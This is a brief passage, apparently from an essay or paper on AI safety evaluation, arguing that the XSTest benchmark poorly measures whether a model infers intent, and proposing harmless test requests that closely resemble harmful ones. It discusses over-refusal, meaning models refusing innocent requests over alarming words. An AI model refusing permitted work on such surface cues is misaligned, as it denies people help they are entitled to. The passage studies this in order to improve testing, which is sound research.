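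XSTest is also the wrong test for this purpose, because its requests contain alarming words but have plainly innocent meanings. A model can learn that "kill" is harmless next to "Python process" without getting better at inferring what people want. Testing a remedy for inferred intent requires harmless requests that share most of their clues with the harmful ones, such as the bakery message from someone whose friend has invited them to visit.
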